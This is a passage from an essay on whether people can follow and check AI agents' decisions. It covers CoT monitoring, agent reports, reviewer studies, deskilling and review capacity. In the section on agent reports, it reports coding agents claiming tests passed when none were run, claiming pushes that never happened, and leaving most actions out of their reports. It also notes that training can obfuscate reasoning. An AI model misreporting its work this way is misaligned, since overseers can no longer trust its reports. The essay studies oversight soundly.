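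Developers can train against a model's reasoning without meaning to. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* accuses Anthropic of this. Penalizing only the model's final output may not be enough to prevent the problem. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* argues that such penalties can also affect how the model reasons. Google avoids training directly against its monitors, but a supervisor cannot tell from a trace whether the developer succeeded in avoiding it.

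### What supervisors get to see

The people supervising a model often see only a summary of its written reasoning, or none of it. Developers may withhold the full text because competitors could use it to train their own models, and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Outside evaluators can get access to the full text by agreement, as the non-profit METR did for a risk assessment in early 2026.

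A summary of a decision's steps gives the reader less to get through, but it can leave out the step they would have objected to. The reader then misses that step, however faithful the original reasoning was. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it had a smaller model summarise the longer stretches of reasoning. The programmer Simon Willison was frustrated at first, then found that this affected only around 5 percent of cases.

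Logs of real work suggest that supervisors may have much less information. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Only 11.5 percent contained any separate record of the agent's thinking, and the typical entry was 40 characters, or about seven words.

A developer usually gets a final message in which the agent reports what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these reports with the agents' stated plans and with the log of tool calls. The agent writes its own plan and report, but the surrounding software records the log automatically.

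On average, a report mentioned 9.4 percent of the agent's actions. Some omission is inevitable, since the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, and a report that covered everything would be as long as the log. Still, the reports gave too little information to reconstruct the work accurately. A language model that tried to infer the types and numbers of actions from the report alone scored about 0.2 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The reports were nearly as incomplete when the developer later kept the agent's code as when they changed it, so an incomplete report is only a weak sign that the code will be changed.

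Besides leaving things out, some reports got things wrong. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no command that would have done so. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. They drew the 99 from claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so the error rate for reports in general is probably lower.

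The plans were no better as a guide to what happened, since agents abandoned an average of 27.7 percent of the steps they had announced. These departures seem to have been harmless in themselves, because developers were no more likely to change the code afterwards. The order of actions in an agent's report tended to match the log when the agent kept to its plan, but the further it departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead (a correlation of 0.55). This measure is crude because a typical report contains only four claims, and 83 percent of the sessions used a single tool, Claude Code. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, reports are most misleading when the agent has departed from its plan, which is when a supervisor most needs to know what it did.

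### What current traces are good for

Current traces don't make the process itself followable. A language model decides by a huge numerical calculation, and its written reasoning is at most part of that calculation, so it doesn't meet Bainbridge's strict requirement. The log of an agent's actions comes closer, since a developer with enough time can go through the commands one by one, but it doesn't show why the agent chose them.

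Traces are useful but unreliable accounts of the process. If a model writes that it is going to fake a test result, the reviewer has an excellent reason to investigate, but the absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Tests for faithfulness don't help with a single decision, because they involve running the model again with a different question or altered reasoning, and a reviewer normally has one trace and a decision to make. The reviewer may find a step they disagree with and correct it without knowing whether it influenced the outcome.

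A trace works best as a separate justification for a decision, and it doesn't have to reflect how the agent made that decision. A developer who doubts that all the tests passed can look for the test run in the log or run the tests again. This works only when there is something to check. If an agent recommends one supplier over another on the grounds that it will have fewer delays, the reviewer can't run a test and has only the agent's stated reasons, which may not be the reasons for its choice.

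## Whether seeing the steps helps people catch errors

A reviewer who has a trace to check still has to notice its errors. Three research groups published experiments in 2026 in which they gave people an AI agent's work and various ways to check it, then counted the mistakes people caught.

### Reviewing a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser for a person. The agent's trace contains its plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents.

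In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. Even with their help, it got a pizza order wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts, a list of tuna appetisers in 5 of 10, and a price comparison for an aquarium in 10 of 12. The aquarium task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and used an estimate. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

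Participants found the trace long, repetitive, and hard to get back into after a break. This is a serious drawback because most of them wanted to leave the agent running while they did other work.

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays and asked people whether the agent's finished answers were correct. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A "citation" display justified the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with ticks beside them, and the assumptions the agent had made. People identified 39 percent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the citations and 65 percent with the specification. The flowchart, which focused most on the process, did worst. But each display had its own set of tasks, with only two wrong answers in each set, so the mistakes in the flowchart's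 set may have been harder to spot. People took longest with the specification, nearly nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half for the other two.

The third study combined the specification with the full trace, so that clicking a requirement showed the relevant action and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

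Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as effect sizes, which express a difference relative to how much individual results vary. Their measure, Hedges' *g*, is

*g = J × (M₁ − M₀) ÷ s*

where *M₁* is the average with the new display, *M₀* is the average with the old one, *s* is the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical result lies from the average), and *J* is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. When people found an error, for example, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old. The difference is −41 seconds, the standard deviation was about 62 and the correction is about 0.97, which gives −0.65. By convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

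| | Old display | New display | Hedges' *g* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when finding an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Effect sizes don't measure certainty. The last column gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and with 12 people the ranges are very wide. The time saving could be zero, and the effect on accuracy could be anything from a medium loss to a large gain. Only the range for the rise in false confidence excludes zero, and it barely does. Across all answers, including those people judged wrongly, the new display saved about 12 seconds.

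People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the old display and 13 with the new one, as calculated from the published averages. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected with the old display but accepted with the new one.

### Why a reasonable process persuades

In the second study, half the participants defended a wrong verdict by saying that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," and added that they could have followed a similar one.

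A sensible plan can still be carried out badly. In most of the failed attempts at the tuna task, the agent went to the right recipe site but never scrolled down to the section with examples of appetisers. A summary of that process contains only sensible steps. A reader who asks whether the steps make sense is checking the plan, not how the agent carried it out. Such a record is only half followable, because the reader understands each step but cannot spot the error.

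The error may also be something the agent failed to do, which won't appear in a list of its actions. A participant in the third study complained that they could check particular facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. The mere presence of evidence reassured others. Many checked the parts where a mistake would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

People also used the process to find errors, so hiding it would not solve the problem. One participant caught a wrong answer by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. People felt lost with the specification, which gave the least information about the process, and went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays.

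Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues filled in the specification's ticks by hand from the agent's reasoning, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick. They suspect that the rows of green ticks contributed to the false confidence.

### Code that passes its checks

Programmers might do better, since they can run the agent's work as well as read about it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In another two, it failed an automatic check, and a comment exposed the problem. In the last two, it contained a silent defect, a mistake that the check didn't catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

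Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed (79 percent), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were barely more confident about the code they had fixed.

In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The example supplied with the task didn't reveal the error, and neither did a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund did reveal it, because the balance should have been zero.

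In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 of these it was generic, such as rerunning an example or telling the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined something specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence of the defect. In five of those 35 cases they didn't understand what the evidence meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. They fixed the defect in the other 26, and fixed two more defects by other routes.

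Time was the clearest difference between success and failure: participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself, so the figures don't prove that slower reviewers find more defects. But participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they succeeded (62 percent against 43), which would fit with reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably predict who would miss a defect.

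Programming skill also mattered. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success rates ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on the refunds task, so the overall rate of 39 percent depends mostly on which six defects were tested.

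### Failing obviously

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Engineers at the time often listed the strengths of people and machines, and counted "graceful degradation" as a human strength, meaning that people get gradually worse under strain instead of breaking down. Bainbridge advised against copying this in computers because a gradual failure is harder to notice.

A silent defect is even harder to notice, because the code looks finished and the check passes. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants readily identified the faulty code when the check failed. The comparison is unfair, because a comment beside the failed check pointed to the mistake, but the result gives Bainbridge's advice some limited support.

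A visible failure may also make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, too few to say how long the effect lasts.

Bainbridge's demand is hard to meet because software can announce only the failures that something detects. If the automatic check had included a refund, it would have revealed the defect. Developers can, however, make the limits of the checking obvious, for instance by listing the requirements that no test covers. The specification display partly did this. Its final version gave a requirement a yellow question mark if the agent hadn't found the information to settle it. One participant had already ranked the earlier version first because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other displays suggested unfounded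 confidence.

### Evidence that people can use

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) thought that traces fail partly because people can only read them. They examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only about 3 steps in 12 had any bearing on the final answer. The rest were steps such as home page loads, abandoned searches and failed clicks.

Their system, HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the pages the agent relied on. It opens them as live web pages, with the agent's searches and filters still in place and the relevant parts highlighted. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It applied the student filter and sorted by price, but searched in Highland Park. A reviewer who sees the location highlighted on the live page can change it to Detroit and see the right answer.

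Fourteen people, mostly from a university, tried HANSEL and an ordinary display that showed the agent's answer with links to its sources. They did eight tasks, and the agent's answer was wrong in half of them. When they reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 with the ordinary display, and they found that the work took less effort with HANSEL. In half of the successful HANSEL trials they never left the interface, but they nearly always left the ordinary display, often to repeat the agent's steps in a browser.

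Participants were 82 percent accurate with HANSEL and 75 percent accurate without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, they found the right answer in 19 of 28 trials with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. Their average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7 with HANSEL. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions and then accepted its answer, much as Grunde-McLaughlin's participants had accepted answers when the process seemed reasonable.

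Saving time without losing accuracy is still a benefit, since the same reviewer can check more answers. But the language model missed about 14 percent of the pages that human annotators considered evidence. If the mistake is on a page the model missed, the reviewer will find it only by going back to the full trace.

### Advice that looks familiar

A reviewer who accepts an agent's answer because they would have done the same thing is judging by resemblance. Air traffic control researchers had already studied this resemblance as "strategic conformance", meaning how closely an automated system's way of solving a problem matches the user's.

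In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013), 16 professional air traffic controllers worked with software that suggested how to keep aircraft apart. The controllers accepted more of the suggestions that matched their own strategy, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. These results might seem to support Bainbridge's requirement that a computer use methods its operator can follow.

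In experiments of this kind, controllers still rejected a quarter of the matching suggestions, even though the researchers had copied these from the controllers' own earlier solutions. In 2015 Westin, Borst and Hilburn tried to find out why in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Nine trainees used two displays. One showed the safe manoeuvres at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed them at every speed at once. The trainees thought the second display helped them understand the suggestions better, but neither the display nor a suggestion's resemblance to their own solutions had much effect on what they did in the simulator. A study of nine people could have detected only a large effect.

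Every suggestion in these experiments solved the conflict, so they measured whether controllers accept good advice. They couldn't show whether controllers would also accept bad advice more readily if it looked like their own. Westin and colleagues cite earlier research in which good explanations increased people's trust and acceptance but could also conceal the automation's errors. A system that supervisors like better may therefore be no safer.

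### With the steps and without them

None of the agent experiments compared people who saw the steps with people who saw only the answer. Both of Grunde-McLaughlin's final displays and both of the displays Zhang and colleagues tested included the full trace, and all of Dissanayake's programmers had the same tools. The direct comparisons come from older experiments with much simpler machines.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), the largest of these studies, reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula that added a set number of dollars for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some participants could see the formula, and others saw only the price it produced. The formula had two factors for some participants and eight for others.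 With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the versions gave the same price, so what people could see was almost the only thing that varied.

People who saw the two-factor formula were better at predicting what price it would give, so they had understood it. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its prices no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-factor version. Their estimates would have been better if they had followed it more closely, because the formula was more accurate than they were.

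The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of how many bedrooms there were, so it priced the apartment far too high. People who saw the formula could see the cause of the mistake, yet they corrected the price less than people who didn't see it. This happened again in a second experiment with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels.

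Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information had distracted people from noticing that the apartment was unusual. In their fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing this out, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Such a warning is more practical than one that announces an error, because software can detect an unusual case without detecting that its own answer is wrong.

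The results are evidence that showing people how a machine works can make them worse at catching its errors. They don't prove that it usually does, because the harm appeared with very unusual apartments and the participants were members of the public, not estate agents.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) reported a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, based on five maze studies with 731 people recruited online. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one, which was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

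The highlighted route reduced how often people accepted a wrong exit on large mazes, but made no detectable difference on small and medium ones. The same route written out as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did no better than showing no route.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by arguing that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it, so an explanation helps only if it makes checking much easier than redoing the task. Showing the route through a small maze saves no effort because the maze is easy to solve anyway. In a large maze, which is hard to solve, following a coloured line by eye takes little effort, but following written directions is about as tiring as solving the maze.

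A simple formula captures the idea. Suppose that *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *q* is the chance that checking would reveal this, *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and *c* is the effort of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

*p × q × L > c*

A reviewer can check either by redoing the task or by following the steps, so *c* is the effort of the easier method. If following the steps takes as much work as redoing the task, the steps don't reduce *c*. This would explain why long written traces help so little, since they are more like the list of directions than the coloured line. It also fits the time people saved with HANSEL.

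The explanation accounts less well for the finding that people saved time without clearly catching more errors. A possible reason, based on the formula, is that a neat display has two effects that cancel out. It makes checking easier, but it may also make people more confident, which lowers their estimate of *p* and so their reason to check. The maze studies wouldn't have revealed this, because the researchers deliberately kept trust as constant as they could. An experiment could test it by asking reviewers, when they first see the display and again after checking, how likely the answer is to be wrong.

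Many of Dissanayake's programmers did check, but their tests had almost no chance of revealing the defect, so *q* was close to zero and they didn't know it. Making those tests easier to run wouldn't have helped, because the programmers needed to know what to test.

Extra effort sometimes helps, too. In the third apartment experiment, participants first estimated all the prices themselves. Those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. The comparison is loose, because the third experiment also had a shorter training phase and showed the apartments in a different order.

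The maze result is also easy to overstate. A highlighted route that runs unbroken from the start to an exit proves that the exit is right, so it is the kind of certificate that Mehlhorn and Näher wanted programs to produce. A route through a wall is visibly wrong, but the trace of an agent that never scrolled down the page contains no such visible sign of the error. In one version of the maze task, the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it went through a wall, and the 15 people who saw this accepted no wrong exits. But software that can detect when a route goes through a wall can reject it without a person.

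### Checking for an hour in a laboratory

All of these participants knew they were supposed to judge the answers, and in several of the studies a researcher was with them. One of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants admitted to switching off mentally when using such systems in ordinary life. Errors were also far more common than they would be with a good agent. Most sessions lasted about an hour, too short to show much of the fatigue that comes with repeated approvals. Most of the experiments also didn't require people to identify the step where the error occurred, which researchers have tested separately.

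These conditions probably made people more careful than usual, but others probably made them less careful. Participants were not going to live in the apartments or lose money on the aquarium passes, and one of Dissanayake's programmers said the tasks had felt too unimportant to deserve more effort. Stakes affect how carefully people check. In the fourth maze study, participants accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

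## Whether supervisors keep the skill to follow decisions

The experiments on checking an agent's work lasted about an hour, so they measured skills people already had. Those skills mattered, since advanced programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners did. But an advanced programmer who spends three years approving an agent's code and writing none may no longer be able to follow a trace that they can follow today.

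Suppose a developer hands all their coding to an agent. With less practice, they become slower to recall details such as how the program handles refunds. They also stop making the small plans and predictions that kept a picture of the program in their head. When they read the agent's trace, they have little to compare it with, so they struggle to tell a wrong step from a right one. If they do notice a fault and take over, they have to relearn the program while repairing it. Carrying out a machine's advice wouldn't keep them in practice either, because, as Bainbridge pointed out, they wouldn't be doing the thinking themselves.

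The developer has lost knowledge of the work, which fades over months or years and takes practice to restore. They have also lost track of what is happening now. People lose track as soon as they stop doing the work, but a skilled person may catch up in half an hour. A supervisor who has the knowledge and is keeping track may still try less hard. All three problems lead to missed errors, so researchers can't tell them apart just by counting missed errors.

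Mitchell and colleagues think supervisors of AI agents have already begun to lose skill, and sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite other people's research and report no experiment of their own. Some of that research covers people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than supervised it. Some of it is developers' own accounts of how dull and distant reviewing has become. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies train models partly on users' approvals, so if tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, models may learn to write smoothly. All this makes a decline plausible, but to show that supervising causes it, someone would have to test supervisors' unaided skill before they start the job and again later, and compare them with people who kept doing the work by hand.

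### Colonoscopies with the software switched off

The closest study to that test comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but they used it only on certain days. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software before and after it was introduced. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). In the three months after, on days when the software was off, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). This was a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it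 remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

These doctors had 27 years' experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the software. If so, they still knew what to look for but had lost the habit of looking carefully.

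The patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also lower than their old rate without it. This difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, either the doctors got so much worse that the software couldn't make up for it, or the patients had fewer adenomas.

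In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With software | After removal |
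|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors' detection rate in the final phase is misleadingly high, because three of those with low rates did few colonoscopies in that phase. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy, they found practically no change from the start.

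The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Polish doctors still had the software on other days and may have looked less carefully without it because they expected it back, whereas the Norwegians had lost it altogether. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have come to rely on it. The studies also counted different things. The Norwegian count left out the smallest polyps, while the Polish doctors may have been missing mainly the less dangerous adenomas, since they found as many advanced ones per colonoscopy as before. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a fall to about 23 percent, so it doesn't rule out a decline nearly as large as the Polish one.

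### Skills that never form

Most of these doctors had learned the job before the software arrived. The next generation of supervisors won't have that advantage. Several experiments in 2026 studied people learning something new with AI.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers two tasks using Trio, a programming library new to all of them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27 (an effect size of 0.74), and hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is a large part of what a reviewer does. Shen and Tamkin think the other developers did better on these questions because they had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them without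 help.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write everything and averaged 39 percent. Four others repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code and averaged 24 percent. Seven asked it only about concepts and averaged 65 percent, although they had to resolve many errors themselves. These groups are tiny, and the people who chose to ask only about concepts may have been keener learners to begin with.

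Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, report a similar gap among 55 computing students who wrote short programs with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group's code scored 89 percent and the search group's scored 69 percent. On a test of what they remembered about the work and the ideas behind it, the ChatGPT group scored 41 percent and the search group 53 percent. Two days later the scores were 39 and 52 percent. Both groups had forgotten little in that time, so the ChatGPT group scored lower because they had learned less to begin with. Anyone who judged the students by their code would have wrongly concluded that the ChatGPT group had learned more, and an employer who judges supervisors by their agents' output could make the same mistake.

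AI help can affect effort as well as knowledge. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 191 of 354 people could ask an AI for the answers to fraction problems. When those 191 later had to work alone, they did worse and gave up more readily than the people who had never had the AI. This looks similar to what Budzyń and colleagues suspected about the Polish doctors.

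Other experiments have found the opposite. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews a trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. In another trial Fan describes, with about a thousand school students learning mathematics, those who practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower in the exam than those who had no AI. Students whose version of the chatbot gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable deficit. Fan concludes that the effect varies with how the AI helps, and that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across the population. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also cautions that brief experiments of this kind don't establish a lasting loss of skill.

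The less encouraging results probably apply better to people who supervise agents, because an agent that does the whole job resembles the chatbot that gives solutions. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to be worse for learning than the chat assistant they studied, since users don't even have to work out what to ask, but they didn't test this.

### The lumberjack effect

Researchers in industrial automation have long disagreed about what happens when a machine takes over more of the work. The degree of automation is low if a system only points out a problem and high if it also chooses a response and carries it out. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. With a higher degree of automation, people performed better in routine conditions and had less work to do, but they knew less about the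 current state of the system and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) didn't find the effect among expert operators doing realistic work in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They accept that the effect was absent but argue that weaknesses in the simulation and the measures prevent any strong conclusion. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether the existing data are a sound basis for designing complex workplaces.

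One likely reason for the difference is that most of the 18 experiments used people with no professional experience of the task. Novices know only what they have seen of the system during the session, so they learn very little if the machine does the work. Experts already know how a plant behaves and may need only a few glances at the panels to catch up.

Automation can also reduce or increase planning, depending on the problem. Bainbridge cites a study of pilots who planned less deeply with the autopilot on when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. When the aircraft itself had a fault, they planned more with the autopilot on, perhaps because it gave them time to think. An experiment could therefore make automation look harmful or helpful, depending on which kind of problem it tests.

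Onnasch's result therefore seems a reasonable warning about inexperienced supervisors, but a much less certain one about experts. The experiments mainly show what people miss by not doing the work at the time, so they aren't evidence that skills fade over the years. The nuclear study doesn't show that skills last, either, because its operators were already experts when it began. An operator who has supervised for ten years and hardly ever run the plant might do much worse in the same simulator.

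### A display that needs no thought

If supervisors cope badly with failures because they don't know what the system is doing, designers could make its actions visible to them. A presentation hosted by NASA recommends this, arguing that transparency helps supervisors stay aware of the situation and so reduces the damage when automation fails.

Bainbridge warned that an operator might learn very little from a display so clear that they can take it in without thinking. Memory research at the time suggested that people remember information better the more they have had to think about its meaning. Bainbridge wrote that it would be ironic if the display that best fits the operator's task turned out not to be the best one to give them.

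Bainbridge offered this as speculation, but the mathematics trial gives it some indirect support, because students who had to do more of the thinking did better later than those who received solutions. Fan connects such results to the well-known finding that practice that feels harder often produces longer-lasting knowledge. However, giving students solutions is different from giving operators a clear display. A clear diagram of a chemical plant could leave the operator more time to think about the plant, while a confusing one might only teach them to read confusing diagrams. Experimenters could test the idea directly by giving one group of new supervisors a clear display and another group a demanding one for some months, then having both groups diagnose faults without their displays.

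If Bainbridge is right, traces that are easy to check could, over time, leave reviewers less able to check them. For instance, highlighting the relevant part of a web page saves reviewers from having to find it, but finding it may be how they learn where agents go wrong. It would be better to have reviewers practise that search in training and keep the displays they use at work clear, since Bainbridge accepted that clear displays always help people react quickly.

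### Keeping in practice

The simplest way to train supervisors is to have them do some of the work by hand, as Bainbridge recommended and as Mitchell and colleagues want for supervisors of AI agents. But in the second period of the Polish study, nearly half of the colonoscopies were done without software, far more manual practice than most employers would allow, and the detection rate in those procedures still fell. Practice may protect people's knowledge without making them try hard.

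Practising without the machine also means losing whatever it would have added. If the software caused the whole improvement among the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, then every hundred colonoscopies they do without it leave about eight patients with a polyp that the doctors would otherwise have found. The software made no measurable difference for the experienced doctors, so nothing measurable is lost when they practise without it. The loss is therefore greatest when the people who most need to learn are practising. Manual practice may also have to be enforced. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway.

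Simulators avoid the risk to patients and plants, and Bainbridge thought that many of them could be cheap. A primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and simple pictures of a control panel are enough for faults that show up in steady readings. Faults that develop over time require a simulator whose readings change, and training fast, accurate reactions requires a realistic, expensive one. For unknown faults, trainers can only teach general strategies and let people practise on problems known only to the trainer. An old project with a few known bugs is a good simulator for code reviewers.

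Another remedy is for supervisors to write down their own decision before they see the machine's. This makes them recall what they know and then shows them where they went wrong. The apartment-price experiments gave weak support for this as a way to catch errors, but that doesn't show it preserves skill over years. It also means doing the job twice, so an organisation could use it only for a sample of decisions.

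Supervisors need to find out how good their prediction was. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which those given direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work as those given only prompts to reflect on it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback on people's own thinking made them rely less on an AI assistant. This is promising, but it doesn't show that they kept their skills.

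Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them. Bainbridge had warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Employers can avoid this by planting the errors in old cases and telling reviewers it is an exercise. If they also repeated the exercise every year without AI, and gave it to colleagues who still do the work by hand, they would find out whether overseeing AI erodes reviewers' skills.

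## How fast decisions can come and still be reviewed

A reviewer in full practice still has only so many minutes in a day. Bainbridge wanted the computer to decide at a rate the operator can follow, and for a stream of separate decisions that rate is easy to work out. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition as

*V × L ≤ C*

where *V* is the number of decisions that need review in a given period, *L* is the time that one proper review takes, and *C* is the reviewer time available. (*L* is a time here, not the loss it stood for in the formula about the effort of checking.)

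Suppose one person spends an eight-hour day reviewing an agent's actions, and each action takes three minutes to check. The reviewer can check 160 actions. If the agent takes 2,000, the reviewer can properly check 8 percent of them and approve the other 1,840 unread, or spend 14.4 seconds on each.

If the agent has to wait for approval, the backlog grows by 1,840 actions a day. After one five-day week it stands at 9,200, more than eleven weeks' work for the reviewer, and few employers would accept that for long.

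Naito describes the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis. The arithmetic is hardly in doubt, but *L* is hard to estimate. Three minutes is an invented figure and may be too low, since the participants in Grunde-McLaughlin's second study spent at least six and a half minutes on each finished answer and still missed many of the wrong ones. *L* also varies greatly between items. Naito compares a ten-page patent application with three claims to a 120-page one with fifty claims and eighty references. The inequality also doesn't show how much worse a review gets when the reviewer has only half or a tenth of *L*.

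In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue, without presenting data, that when decisions come faster than some threshold, review collapses instead of getting gradually worse. In their account, the reviewer stops looking at the change itself and relies on signs such as a passed automatic check, which they call "ritual review". This doesn't show in the records, because an approval looks the same whether or not the reviewer understood what they were approving.

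The company in the example could hire twelve more reviewers, but Naito objects that this only delays the overload if the load keeps growing. If the load grows by 30 percent a year, doubling capacity once delays the overload by 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Slowing the growth helps more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. Naito has in mind institutions that anyone can send work to, such as the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. A company that runs its own agents is better placed, because it decides how many to run. But it may lose count if agents start other agents, and Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that oversight can saturate faster than people can step in.

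### Faults that take seconds

The inequality is about the volume of decisions, but a single decision can also come too fast to review, even for a reviewer with nothing else to do.

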